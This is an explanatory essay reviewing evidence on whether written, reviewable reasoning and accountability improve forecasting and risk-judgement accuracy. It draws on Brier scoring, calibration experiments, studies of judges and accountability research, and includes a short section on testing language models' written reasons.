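# Does Written, Reviewable Reasoning Make Forecasts and AI Safety Judgements More Accurate?

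## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

Documented reasoning means writing down the reasons for a forecast or risk judgement so that other people can check the evidence and follow the steps. Intelligence agencies require it of their analysts, some forecasting platforms and grantmakers encourage it, and AI developers publish written arguments for judging the risks of their models acceptable. Defenders of the practice tend not to distinguish the claim that written reasons make conclusions more accurate from the claim that they make it easier to hold people accountable for those conclusions, though either could be true without the other.

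In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the probability that a bill will become law by the end of the year. Both answer 20%, but only the second adds a rationale, meaning the written reasons for the forecast. The second forecaster writes that 15 of the last 50 bills to get this far by this month passed in time, a base rate of 30%, and links to the legislature's records. The rationale also links to an interview in which the committee chair said she would hold no hearing before November. The forecaster subtracts ten percentage points for the delay, and would raise the forecast to 35% if the chair changed her mind.

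A reader who doubts the documented forecast can look up the 50 bills or argue that ten points is too little, while a reader of the bare 20% can only trust it or not. But if the bill fails, both forecasts were equally accurate, and they get the same score under any rule that considers only the number. So documentation can improve accuracy only by changing a number, either this forecaster's or someone else's. The same applies to a safety assessment, in which an assessor judges, before anyone knows the outcome, whether a system's risk is acceptable.

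### Who asks for written reasons

The best-known statement of the norm, which Muehlhauser (2017) calls reasoning transparency, was written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. To help readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?", his main advice is to open with a summary linked to the fuller argument, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and state how confident the writer is in each major claim and what support they have for it. The support can be weak, such as a skim of some studies, expert opinion the writer cannot assess, or a vague impression, as long as the writer says so. One of his examples is a rapid review whose author says they spent less than an hour on it.

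Muehlhauser does not claim that any of this guarantees accuracy. When he attaches a checkable prediction to one of his claims about clinical trials, he explains that readers need not assume his predictions are well calibrated; he wants them to see what he is claiming and on what basis. Another of his examples is a table of factors bearing on how likely various animals are to be conscious. He says, with unusual honesty, that he first produced the probabilities by intuition, then reflected on what seemed to be influencing them, and then filled in the table. The table therefore could not have improved the probabilities unless he changed them afterwards.

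Grantmakers had other reasons for publishing their thinking. In *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) recalls wondering why large foundations did not write more about the thinking behind their giving, to share knowledge and influence others. Open Philanthropy, however, decided that trying to explain its thinking near-comprehensively was the wrong goal, though it thought this suited GiveWell, a charity evaluator that exists to make public recommendations. Muehlhauser counts 125 endnotes in one GiveWell charity review and thinks that much effort probably isn't worthwhile for most analysts.

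The demand is older and more formal in intelligence work. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reproduces the standards that the US Director of National Intelligence set for analysts in 2007. Analysts must describe the reliability of their sources, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption, argue logically, consider alternatives where appropriate and explain any change from earlier judgements. Accurate judgement comes last on the list, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish. Some of the reluctance to judge analysts on accuracy is about fairness, since they do not control events and can reason well and still be wrong.

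Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, score the numbers and discard most of the reasons. Schwarz, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, argue that this loses most of the value. A tournament needs 30 or more questions per entrant to identify the best forecasters statistically, and few people can spend ten hours on each, so a sensible competitor gets every answer roughly right and moves on. Some forecasters told Schwarz that they had spent longer preparing a public talk about one question than they would on a typical question in a tournament with big prizes. Schwarz and colleagues want rationales to include facts with sources, reasons that people on opposite sides have already debated, and above all models in which a reader can change an input and see how the conclusion changes. Schwarz runs FutureSearch, a company that builds a forecasting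 system around such rationales, and was previously chief technology officer of the forecasting platform Metaculus.

Most of the essay is about knowledge and persuasion, and so is its evidence. Schwarz and colleagues point to eight "adversarial collaborations" from 2019, in which two people with opposed views on a controversy wrote a joint summary of the evidence. Four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion. This is encouraging evidence that written argument can produce agreement, but the pairs could have agreed on something false.

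Critics commenting on the essay thought the gap it described was smaller than it claimed. One, from Open Philanthropy's forecasting programme, replied that rationales take effort to produce and that a bare number is often enough, just as people don't need a meteorologist's reasons if the forecasts have a good track record. Even without a track record, bare numbers show when opinion has shifted and where two people disagree, which helps to identify the questions where reasons are worth having. The same commenter suspected that some people ask for rationales because they distrust the numbers, which more text might not fix. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had reviewed a draft, thought that what the essay called for was better described as in-depth research. This disagreement is partly about wording, but it matters for testing. If "adding a rationale" means adding 50 hours of research, any gain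 in accuracy may come entirely from the research rather than the writing.

### What accuracy means

Accuracy here means how close stated probabilities are to what happened, regardless of how well anyone argued for them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, where lower is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. In this version, scores range from 0 to 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

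Other researchers add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including the event's not happening. The same forecast then scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, the scale runs from 0 to 2, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.50. For yes-or-no questions, this method always gives double the score of the first method. A score of 0.18 can therefore be very good or mediocre depending on the method, so comparing two studies requires checking which one each used.

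Because the error is squared, a forecaster can expect her best score when she reports exactly what she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has probability p and reports f. Her expected score on the 0 to 1 scale is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p. If she thinks 70% and says 70%, she expects 0.21; if she says 90% to sound decisive, she expects 0.25. Because of the second term, even someone who knows the true odds of an uncertain event can't expect a perfect score. On events with a true 20% chance, the best average score anyone can expect in the long run is 0.16.

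Schwarz and colleagues gave Metaculus's score in 2024 as 0.11 over all questions and 0.182 on questions about AI. Under a conversion that Kučinskas and colleagues suggest, a person would score 0.11 by giving a probability of 67% to everything that happened and 33% to everything that did not. A score of 0.182 corresponds to 57% and 43%, which is not much better than answering 50% every time.

A forecast's Brier score, which measures its accuracy, can be calculated only once the outcome is known. Schwarz describes spending half a day forecasting how the US Supreme Court would rule in a forthcoming case, and improving his Brier score with each hour of modelling. Because the court had not yet ruled, he could only feel that the forecast was improving. He may have been right, but the main difficulty in this subject is that writing a careful rationale produces that feeling whether or not the forecast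 has improved.

A Brier score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a standard decomposition in which the score equals uncertainty plus miscalibration minus discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

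Suppose there are 100 questions and 30 of the events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all, and her score on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.21. A colleague sorts the questions into 50 at 10%, of which 5 happen, and 50 at 50%, of which 25 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his sorting improves his score by 0.04, to 0.17. If he had sorted the questions the same way but said 0% and 60%, miscalibration would have worsened his score by 0.01, to 0.18. Written reasons might help with either ability. Having to state a base rate should mostly help calibration, while finding evidence specific to each case should help discrimination.

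Counting errors instead of scoring probabilities can make greater caution look like greater accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons, but who differ in how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. The most cautious analyst has the fewest false alarms and the most misses. A system of accountability can only move analysts along this trade-off unless it changes how they process information or what information they process. A documentation rule that only made analysts more cautious would cut false alarms but increase misses, so an agency that counted only false alarms would conclude that the rule had worked.

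### Five routes from a document to a better number

Writing a rationale might change the writer's own forecast. As she sets out the steps, she may notice that her base rate was wrong, or that her three arguments are one argument in different words, and change the number before anyone else sees it. This doesn't require a reviewer. Expecting review can affect the forecast even earlier, because a forecaster who knows that a colleague will open her links may look harder for evidence.

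A written rationale may also give other forecasters a fact they lacked, and it helps anyone who has to combine several forecasts. A FutureSearch employee, commenting on the company's essay, described a president whose advisers each put about 70% on a terrorist leader being at a certain location. The best combined estimate depends on whether the advisers share sources, which the percentages alone don't show. It may be 70% if they all relied on the same few sources, but it should be higher if their sources were separate. With three independent advisers and even odds to begin with, it comes to about 93%.

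A reviewer, unlike an ordinary reader, can send the work back. She may catch a misread table or an overlooked alternative, provided she can tell a good argument from a bad one and has the authority to change the conclusion. Finally, the forecaster can learn from the written record later. When the bill dies, she can check whether the committee's delay killed it, as she had argued, or something she never considered. This comes too late to improve the original forecast, but it may improve the next one.

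Written, reviewable reasoning could also make judgements less accurate. A writer can talk herself into a view by defending it, and a fluent rationale for a wrong answer can persuade readers. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that analysts under this kind of scrutiny focus on convincing superiors of their rigour instead of trying to understand the world.

Much depends on what the reviewer judges. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, distinguish process accountability, under which people answer for how they reasoned whatever the result, from outcome accountability, under which they answer for their results however they reached them. Hybrid accountability combines the two. Under pure process accountability, the documented 20% forecast on the bill could earn full marks even if the bill passed, while the same forecast without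 a rationale could earn none. Under pure outcome accountability, the two would always get the same score. A requirement to document is normally a form of process accountability, because a supervisor can read a rationale today but may have to wait years for the outcome.

### Selection and effect

Comparing forecasters who choose to write rationales with those who do not provides almost no evidence by itself that writing helps, because the writers may already be better forecasters. Conscientious people, for example, may both write more and forecast well. Suppose 40 people on a platform choose to write reasons and average 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better, while the other 60 average 0.22. The platform's mean is (40 × 0.16 + 60 × 0.22) / 100 = 0.196. If the managers notice this gap and make writing compulsory, but nobody's forecasts change, the mean stays at 0.196 and the original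 40 still score better than the other 60.

If compulsory writing improved the 60's mean score from 0.22 to 0.20, the overall mean would fall from 0.196 to 0.184. The policy's effect would be that difference of 0.012, which can't be inferred from the 0.06 gap that management noticed. Selection can also happen within one person. Forecasters may write at length on the questions they know most about and give only a number on the rest, so even comparing one person's documented and undocumented forecasts isn't fair.

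A clean test therefore needs the experimenter to assign forecasters at random to write or not, rather than letting them choose. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to the three kinds of accountability, but not to the comparison group with no accountability. To tell the routes apart, an experiment also needs other groups, such as one whose rationales nobody will read and one that sees other people's numbers without their reasons.

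All the groups must also answer the same questions, because luck is large compared with any likely effect. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 or 0.64 depending on what happens. Over 100 unrelated questions with a true chance of 20%, luck alone typically moves the average by about 0.024, twice the improvement in the invented platform. When both groups answer the same questions, most of that luck affects their scores equally and cancels out in the comparison.

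Finally, the test needs questions whose outcomes become known, and rationales that are fixed before then. Another commenter on *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, who works in drug development, recommended sealing the assessment of a rationale in advance, so that hindsight cannot make a lucky call look well reasoned. This is easy enough for bills and elections, but much harder for the judgements that matter most in AI safety. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% does worse on the Brier score than one who says 1% by an average of 0.00008, a difference no tournament could detect. A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Tetlock and Mellers mention the still-disputed case of Y2K, the feared computer failures at the turn of the millennium, where the prediction may have looked wrong because people acted on it. They list seven objections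 of this sort to scoring analysts on accuracy, and report that supporters of scoring reply that rough measures with known limitations are vastly better than none.

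## Does writing down reasons change the writer's own accuracy?

The best-known experiments on whether giving reasons improves the writer's own judgement are more than forty years old and used general-knowledge questions, not forecasts. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wanted to explain why people are so often overconfident. In earlier experiments, people who said they were 90% sure of an answer were right only about 75% of the time, and those who said they were certain were wrong about 20% of the time, even though they were willing to bet money on their answers.

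People may be overconfident because they have a reasonable sense of what they know but are bad at turning it into numbers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had already trained people by giving them feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round, as if people had simply learned to state lower numbers. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so difficulty with numbers could not be the whole problem. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people also look for evidence in favour of the answer they prefer and neglect the rest. If so, making people write down reasons for and against their answer should help.

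### Reasons for and against

The volunteers, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, answered questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They answered ten scored questions this way. For the next ten, they first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rate how strong each reason was. This took about three minutes a question.

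Among the 68 people whose answers Koriat and colleagues could analyse, overconfidence (the average stated probability minus the percentage of right answers) fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The Brier score, on the 0 to 1 scale, improved from 0.246 to 0.209. These people got 63% of the answers right, so saying "63%" every time would have given them a score of 0.233, which is better than their starting score.

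The improvement has three parts. The uncertainty part of the score fell from 0.233 to 0.221. It is fixed when everyone forecasts the same events, but here each person was in effect forecasting "my answer is right", so it could shrink as people got more answers right. Miscalibration fell from 0.022 to 0.005, and discrimination rose from 0.009 to 0.018. Only the change in calibration was statistically significant, although the other two changes make up slightly more than half of the total gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that writing reasons made people's confidence more realistic, but much weaker evidence that it helped them find the right answer or tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

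Koriat and colleagues then asked which reasons had produced the effect. In a new experiment, 200 people answered 30 scored questions in the ordinary way and then 30 more with a short writing task. This time they chose an answer first, then wrote one or two reasons, then gave a probability. The table shows how each group changed between the ordinary questions and the questions with reasons. The top row shows the earlier experiment.

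| What people wrote | People analysed | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) | Miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every reason for and against both answers | 68 | 62.9% to 66.9% | 9.1 to 2.8 | 0.022 to 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 66 | 62.4% to 62.2% | 9.8 to 9.4 | 0.020 to 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 55 | 63.8% to 65.3% | 7.4 to 5.2 | 0.015 to 0.009 |
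| One reason of each kind | 68 | 64.5% to 64.6% | 6.7 to 5.7 | 0.012 to 0.006 |

Writing a reason against their answer significantly improved people's calibration, while writing a reason in favour had almost no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Since both groups had to write something, this difference counts against the idea that any extra effort helps. Practice is also an unlikely explanation, because calibration showed no trend over the 30 ordinary questions or the 30 that followed.

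Koriat and colleagues conclude that only contrary reasons helped, but their data are weak evidence that writing a contrary reason had a different effect from writing one reason of each kind. Miscalibration fell by 0.006 in both groups, though the change was significant only in the group that wrote a contrary reason. The fall in overconfidence was not significant in either group. It is safer to conclude that writing only a supporting reason does not help, and that writing a single contrary reason helps a little.

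People also found contrary reasons hard to write. Of the 66 people asked for one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis (the result held when they were included). People asked for one reason of each kind often wrote a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one. Koriat and colleagues had another 44 people write their reasons before choosing an answer, but this brought no improvement, perhaps because people can still choose privately first. People may need to be asked for every contrary reason, as in the original experiment, before they move away from the case they have already made to themselves.

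Even then, people made little use of the contrary reasons they had written. In the experiment with the full lists, confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer, but 0.00 with the strength of the reasons against it and 0.03 with the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer. If people had weighed the contrary reasons, they should have been less confident on the questions where those reasons were strong. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowered confidence in general, but that people still used supporting reasons to decide which answers to be more confident about.

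That makes the exercise look rather like a hint to be less confident. Two of the same researchers raised this possibility three years later in *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983). The paper observes that few methods of reducing overconfidence had worked, and that those that had may have succeeded by showing people which way to move their answers, without giving them a better sense of how much they knew. Such a hint improves an overconfident person's Brier score, but it would worsen an underconfident person's score and would not help anyone see which of two events is more likely.

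A question about the Sabines is also very different from a real forecast. In a similar exercise, lawyers predicted the results of their own cases, and giving reasons why they might not achieve their stated goals did not improve their calibration. Calibration matters in forecasting because a decision maker can do little with a forecast without knowing how much confidence to place in it (Fischhoff and MacGregor, *Subjective confidence in forecasts*, 1982).

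The bias seems to be general. *Known Unknowns* (2015) cites several researchers, including Hoch (1985), who found that people concentrate on the evidence for whichever hypothesis is in front of them. It suggests that this partly explains the overconfidence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 war. Asking forecasters to list everything that could make their forecast wrong is therefore closer to what worked than asking them to "explain your forecast", which encourages the kind of supporting reasons that had no effect in Oregon.

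### How giving reasons can do harm

Explaining why something might happen can make it seem more likely. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this tendency, known as the explanation effect, in 1991. Someone who has just worked out how a bill could fail can easily recall that story when she gives her probability, but she has no equally vivid story about it passing. Writing a one-sided rationale could therefore increase overconfidence. It did not in the Oregon experiment, where the average stated probability was 72.2% without a supporting reason and 71.6% with one. But those people had already chosen their answers and had probably thought of reasons for them. The risk should be greater for an analyst whose manager tells her which scenario to write up.

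Another danger is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words. Someone may like a painting for many reasons he couldn't list. When asked to explain, he mentions the colour because it sounds like a sensible reason, and then gives it more weight than he did before. A forecaster might similarly give a striking fact about a case more weight than a dull base rate.

Halberstadt and Levine (1999), in *Effects of reasons analysis on the accuracy of predicting basketball games*, tested whether analysing reasons makes sports predictions less accurate. They suspected that people who analyse their reasons either bring the wrong information to mind or have trouble combining it. Their subjects were self-described basketball experts, who predicted the eight games in one round of the American college championship in 1995 and 1996. Some listed three reasons for each prediction, while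 the others were told to go with their gut feelings and avoid analysis. According to *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book on predicting the same championship, the people who gave reasons picked 65.2% of winners and those who relied on intuition picked 70.4%. The betting market's favourites won 78.1% of the time.

The chapter also describes a study in which the people who did best on a 25-question basketball exam were the worst at picking winners. Their stated reasons showed that they relied too often on specific knowledge of the game and too little on the teams' past performance. This fits the idea that giving reasons leads people to neglect base rates, but the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't test whether writing down reasons changed their accuracy.

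Halberstadt and Levine's result is limited evidence that giving reasons makes predictions less accurate. The difference of 5.2 percentage points is less than half a game in a round of eight. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise for those particular games, but not for games in general, and a couple of upsets that the reasoners happened to get wrong could produce a gap of this size. The experiment also had no group that made predictions in its usual way. Since one group had to analyse and the other had to avoid analysis, the difference could mean that reasons hurt or that relying on intuition helped.

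More recently, the effect has failed to replicate. Langbehn ran five experiments for a master's thesis, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts* (2023), and relying on gut feeling made people neither more accurate nor more confident in any of them. This is a thesis, but five failures to replicate should count for more than one success over a handful of games. The results don't support written reasons either, because Langbehn concludes that choosing between gut feeling and reasoned analysis is unlikely to affect sports forecasts at all.

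### Gaining accuracy without gaining knowledge

There is a way for written reasons to improve forecasts even if the writer learns nothing from them. Psychologists who study judgement use what they call the lens model, in which a forecaster can't see the outcome itself and has to judge it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. In a simplified form, the model is:

accuracy = task predictability × knowledge × consistency

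Accuracy here is the correlation between a forecaster's judgements and the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a different measure from the Brier score. Task predictability is the correlation a forecaster would achieve by giving every cue the best possible weight. Knowledge is how closely the forecaster's own weights match the best ones, and consistency is how reliably they apply their own weights from one case to the next.

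Suppose a forecaster rates bills by their number of sponsors, their progress in committee and the time left in the session. The best possible use of these cues would give a correlation of 0.7 with outcomes. Her weights are good but not perfect, so her knowledge is 0.8. Her consistency is only 0.70, because she sometimes forgets the calendar or lets a news story distract her. Her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.39. If writing out her reasons makes her go through the same cues every time and raises her consistency to 0.85, her accuracy rises to 0.48, though her knowledge stays the same. Perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.56.

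Under the same equation, the gain could disappear if writing also leads her to favour the cues that sound best on paper. If her knowledge fell from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, her accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.36, lower than when she wrote nothing. Writing lowers her accuracy here if it reduces her knowledge below about 0.66. She would then be applying a worse method more consistently, and her rationales might look excellent, because a reader can see that she considered the same things each time but not that she weighted them badly.

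The simplified equation also leaves out anything the forecaster detects that a weighted sum of cues would miss. Some expertise may depend on detecting such things. Halberstadt and Levine suggested, among other things, that basketball experts have an automatic skill, like riding a bicycle, which thinking disrupts. Having to list cues could reduce accuracy more for a forecaster with such a skill.

Koriat and colleagues found a gain in calibration, which is different from a gain in consistency. If a forecaster lowers all her probabilities by five points, her calibration may improve a great deal, but the correlation between her forecasts and the outcomes stays the same. Under the lens model, better consistency should improve discrimination. Discrimination did double in the experiment with full lists of reasons, but the change was not statistically significant, and the participants were answering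 assorted trivia questions, with no common set of cues to apply consistently.

### Judges who write before they decide

Courts have more experience with requiring written reasons than any forecasting platform. American judges say "it won't write" about a decision that they find they can't justify when they try to write the reasons for it. Katz and Zamir (2025) explain in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that people expect written reasons to improve decisions both because writing makes judges deliberate and because reasons make judges more accountable. An experiment on the effect of deliberation has to make judges write without changing who will hold them to account.

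Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this with serving Chinese judges. In one case, men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and knocked them down, and one died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and give a sentence. Some judges also read that the woman was a government official, that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribe. The bribe had no bearing on self-defence but gave those judges a reason to dislike her.

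Liu ran the experiment with 145 judges on a training course in Zhejiang province. Among those who decided straight away, the average sentence was 0.74 years without the information about the bribe and 2.04 years with it, a gap of 1.30 years. Other judges first had to write down the reasons that might justify each verdict. Their average sentence was 0.62 years without the information and 0.96 years with it, a gap of 0.34 years. With so few judges in each group, the difference between the two gaps was significant only at the 10% level in this sample. The published article reports a significant effect.

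In the lens model, the bribe is a cue that should have had no weight, and writing reasons brought the judges' weights closer to what the law requires. Judges who wrote reasons still counted unpleasant facts about a defendant when the law made them relevant. In a second case, about a waiter who stole from his co-workers, some judges read that he had recently been in prison for theft, which the law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Reading this added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons.

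It is less clear that the writing itself made the difference. Liu had another group of judges wait a minute before deciding the self-defence case, without writing anything, and their average sentences were 0.65 and 0.98 years, nearly the same as for the judges who wrote. If a minute's pause does as much as a written opinion, then the benefit comes from thinking again, and writing is one rather laborious way to make people do that. The verdicts hint slightly that writing does more. With the bribe, the conviction rate was about 15 percentage points higher among judges who decided at once and about 14 points higher among those who waited, but slightly lower among those who wrote. None of these differences was statistically significant.

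The pattern in the judges' confidence resembles the one in the Oregon experiments. In the self-defence case, judges who wrote reasons first were 64.4% confident on average, compared with 71.6% for those who decided at once. In the theft case, the judges who wrote reasons were more confident (76.3% compared with 69.8%), though this difference was only marginally significant. Liu argues that writing creates doubt only when it exposes a biased first reaction, and that the theft case didn't provoke one. A simpler possible explanation is that the judges had to write reasons for both verdicts in the self-defence case, but in the theft case they had to write only why the sentence they were going to give was appropriate. Arguing both sides lowered confidence and arguing one side may have raised it, as the explanation effect would predict. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show which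 explanation is right.

Judges often have a clerk draft their opinions. In a further experiment in the published article, Liu found that delegating the reasons in this way reinforced the judges' biases. So if writing reasons helps the person making the judgement, an organisation should not expect the same benefit when someone else writes them.

These experiments cannot show whether the judges became more accurate in the way that forecasts can be checked against outcomes, because nobody will ever observe whether the woman was truly guilty of manslaughter. Liu instead measured the influence of something that should not have mattered. This is a reasonable substitute, because an irrelevant influence can only add error in the long run, but it does not show how much error remains.

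### Do the reasons describe what produced the judgement?

Liu's judges wrote before deciding. When judges write afterwards, as many forecasters do, their reasons can leave out the factor that most influenced the decision. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave real judges an appeal and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would have the larger one. The rate at which judges affirmed the earlier decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, yet their written reasons discussed only the precedent and policy, not the defendant's characteristics.

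A reader could have checked every citation in those opinions without finding what really influenced the judges. Spamann and Klöhn found it only because they had given similar judges a different defendant. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, also experimented on Chinese judges and showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a decision biased by an improper influence. Judges who do this need not be lying. Muehlhauser also filled in his table on animal consciousness after reaching his probabilities, but he told his readers so.

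If a writer doesn't know what led her to a judgement, checking her stated reasons won't lead her to the error. Listing contrary reasons can still help, because they can lower her confidence without her having to identify where it came from.

### Language models that give reasons

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also forecast with or without written reasons, and in some respects they are easier to test than people. A researcher can give the same model the same question twice, asking once for only a number and once for reasons followed by a number. If the runs are separate, nothing carries over between them, so practice can't affect the results. The outcome must become known after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model may be recalling it.

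Even this comparison needs a control like Liu's one-minute wait. A language model does computation for each piece of text it produces, so a model that writes a page before answering has done more computation than one that answers at once. If its forecast is better, the improvement may come from the content of the reasons or from the extra computation alone. Different prompts raise the same issue as the different instructions in Oregon, because "explain your answer" and "list what would make your answer wrong" call for different kinds of thinking.

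Developers commonly train models on written explanations as well as answers, on the theory that the models will learn better from them. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that training on rationales sometimes made models perform worse. It also sometimes made them more reliable, even compared with the same models before training. Performance and reliability tended to improve together, and both depended on how difficult the task was. This is only indirect evidence about forecasting, because the study examined what models learn from rationales, not whether a trained model forecasts better when it writes one. The original work was also done in January 2024, on models much older than the current ones. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that adding explanations must help.

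Written reasons could improve a model's forecast without showing everything that produced it. When a model writes its reasons first, it uses them as part of the text from which it generates the forecast, so they can affect the number. In this respect they are more like the reasons of Liu's judges than like an opinion written after the verdict. But the forecast also depends on the rest of the prompt and on the model's training, and the written reasons may omit some of these influences. For example, a forecast could shift because the question named a disliked politician, while the reasons discussed only opinion polls.

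The experiment used on the judges also works on a model, and costs much less. A researcher can change the politician's name, run the question again, and see whether the forecast changes and whether the reasons mention the name. She can also delete or reverse one of the written steps and let the model continue from there. If the final probability stays the same, that step probably didn't affect the forecast. A reviewer who has only the finished rationale can check its facts and arithmetic, but can't tell whether the name or the step affected the forecast.

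## Does expecting to be judged on one's reasoning improve accuracy?

For more than forty years, psychologists have studied how people's judgement changes when they expect others to review it. They call this accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) defines it as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others, and reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

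Researchers who wanted accountability to reduce bias later used a form of it in which people learn, before they see the evidence, that they will be answerable, and do not know what their audience thinks. Sluga's doctoral thesis, *Hour of Judgment*, traces this form to that review.

The theory behind these conditions comes from Tetlock, who assumed that people want approval and would rather not think too hard. People who know their audience's opinion can win approval with little thought by agreeing with it, but those who don't know it have to prepare for objections from any direction, so they consider more sides of the question. In one of Tetlock's early experiments, people took positions on controversial social issues. Their answers moved towards the audience's views when they knew what those were, and their private notes showed more complex thinking when they didn't.

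Accountability works better when people know about it in advance, because those who have already committed to an answer tend to use the extra thought to defend it. Tetlock found that expecting to justify a judgement reduced the undue influence of whatever people read first, but only if they knew before they started reading that they would have to do so. If an organisation asks for a written justification after making its decision, the request probably comes too late to improve that decision.

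### The laboratory case for judging the process

Most of the early evidence favoured process accountability (being judged on one's reasoning) over outcome accountability (being judged on results). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists studies in which process accountability made people more attentive and less inclined to keep spending money on failing projects. In the study closest to forecasting, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people gave better-calibrated probabilities when they had to answer for their procedure rather than their accuracy.

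Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested two explanations for the effects of outcome accountability, and neither has held up well. The first was that it might put people under too much stress, but Sluga points out that the one experiment to measure stress found similar levels under outcome and process accountability. The second was that it adds pressure but no advice, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, but Sluga notes that the usual instructions for process accountability contain hardly any advice either. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that people who had to answer for their procedure did not look at more information.

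The advantage also depends on the task, as de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011). People predicted the popularity of phones designed for the elderly from features such as colour and shape, and learned the true figure after each prediction. Some knew they would later have to explain how to work out a phone's popularity and would be judged only on the quality of their argument, while others knew they would be judged only on their accuracy.

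The first group predicted better when each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. It did no better on harder tasks in which the features interacted, as they would if buyers liked red only on small phones. Working out the effect of each feature separately is a good method only if the effects add together, and in many real forecasts they don't. For example, a long list of sponsors may greatly improve a bill's chances if the committee chair allows a hearing, but make no difference if she refuses.

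Very few researchers have tried to independently replicate these findings. Sluga repeated the phone experiment at the same university, and one of the original researchers checked the materials. People who had to explain themselves again predicted somewhat better, but the advantage was about half the original size and too uncertain to rule out zero. Their confidence was no better calibrated, although, unlike the participants in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, they were not held accountable for their probabilities. Another team recently tried to replicate the finding about spending more on failing investments and failed.

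Another study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no effect on either. But van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which a focus on process led to better funding decisions than a focus on outcomes. The laboratory advantage may well be real, but it looks smaller and less reliable than it did in the 1990s.

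Greater thoroughness can also reduce accuracy. People tend to make worse judgements when they read irrelevant details alongside relevant ones. Sluga cites some evidence that having to justify the judgement strengthens this effect, though the results of other studies conflict with this. A forecaster who wants to show a reviewer that she has considered everything may give weight to irrelevant details.

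### Audiences with known views

Laboratory process accountability is also unusual. According to Patil and colleagues' review, participants in most of the experiments did not know what their evaluators would consider a good procedure. Analysts in a real organisation usually know the approved methods and often know what their manager believes. The easiest way for them to look careful is to use methods the manager already accepts, whether or not those methods work.

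The same pressure can change the conclusion itself. In the example of the bill, a forecaster who knows that her manager expects it to pass could raise her forecast from 20% to 35% and find respectable reasons for the new number. According to Sluga, managers who have to justify performance ratings to their staff tend to give higher ones. In another experiment, reported in *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

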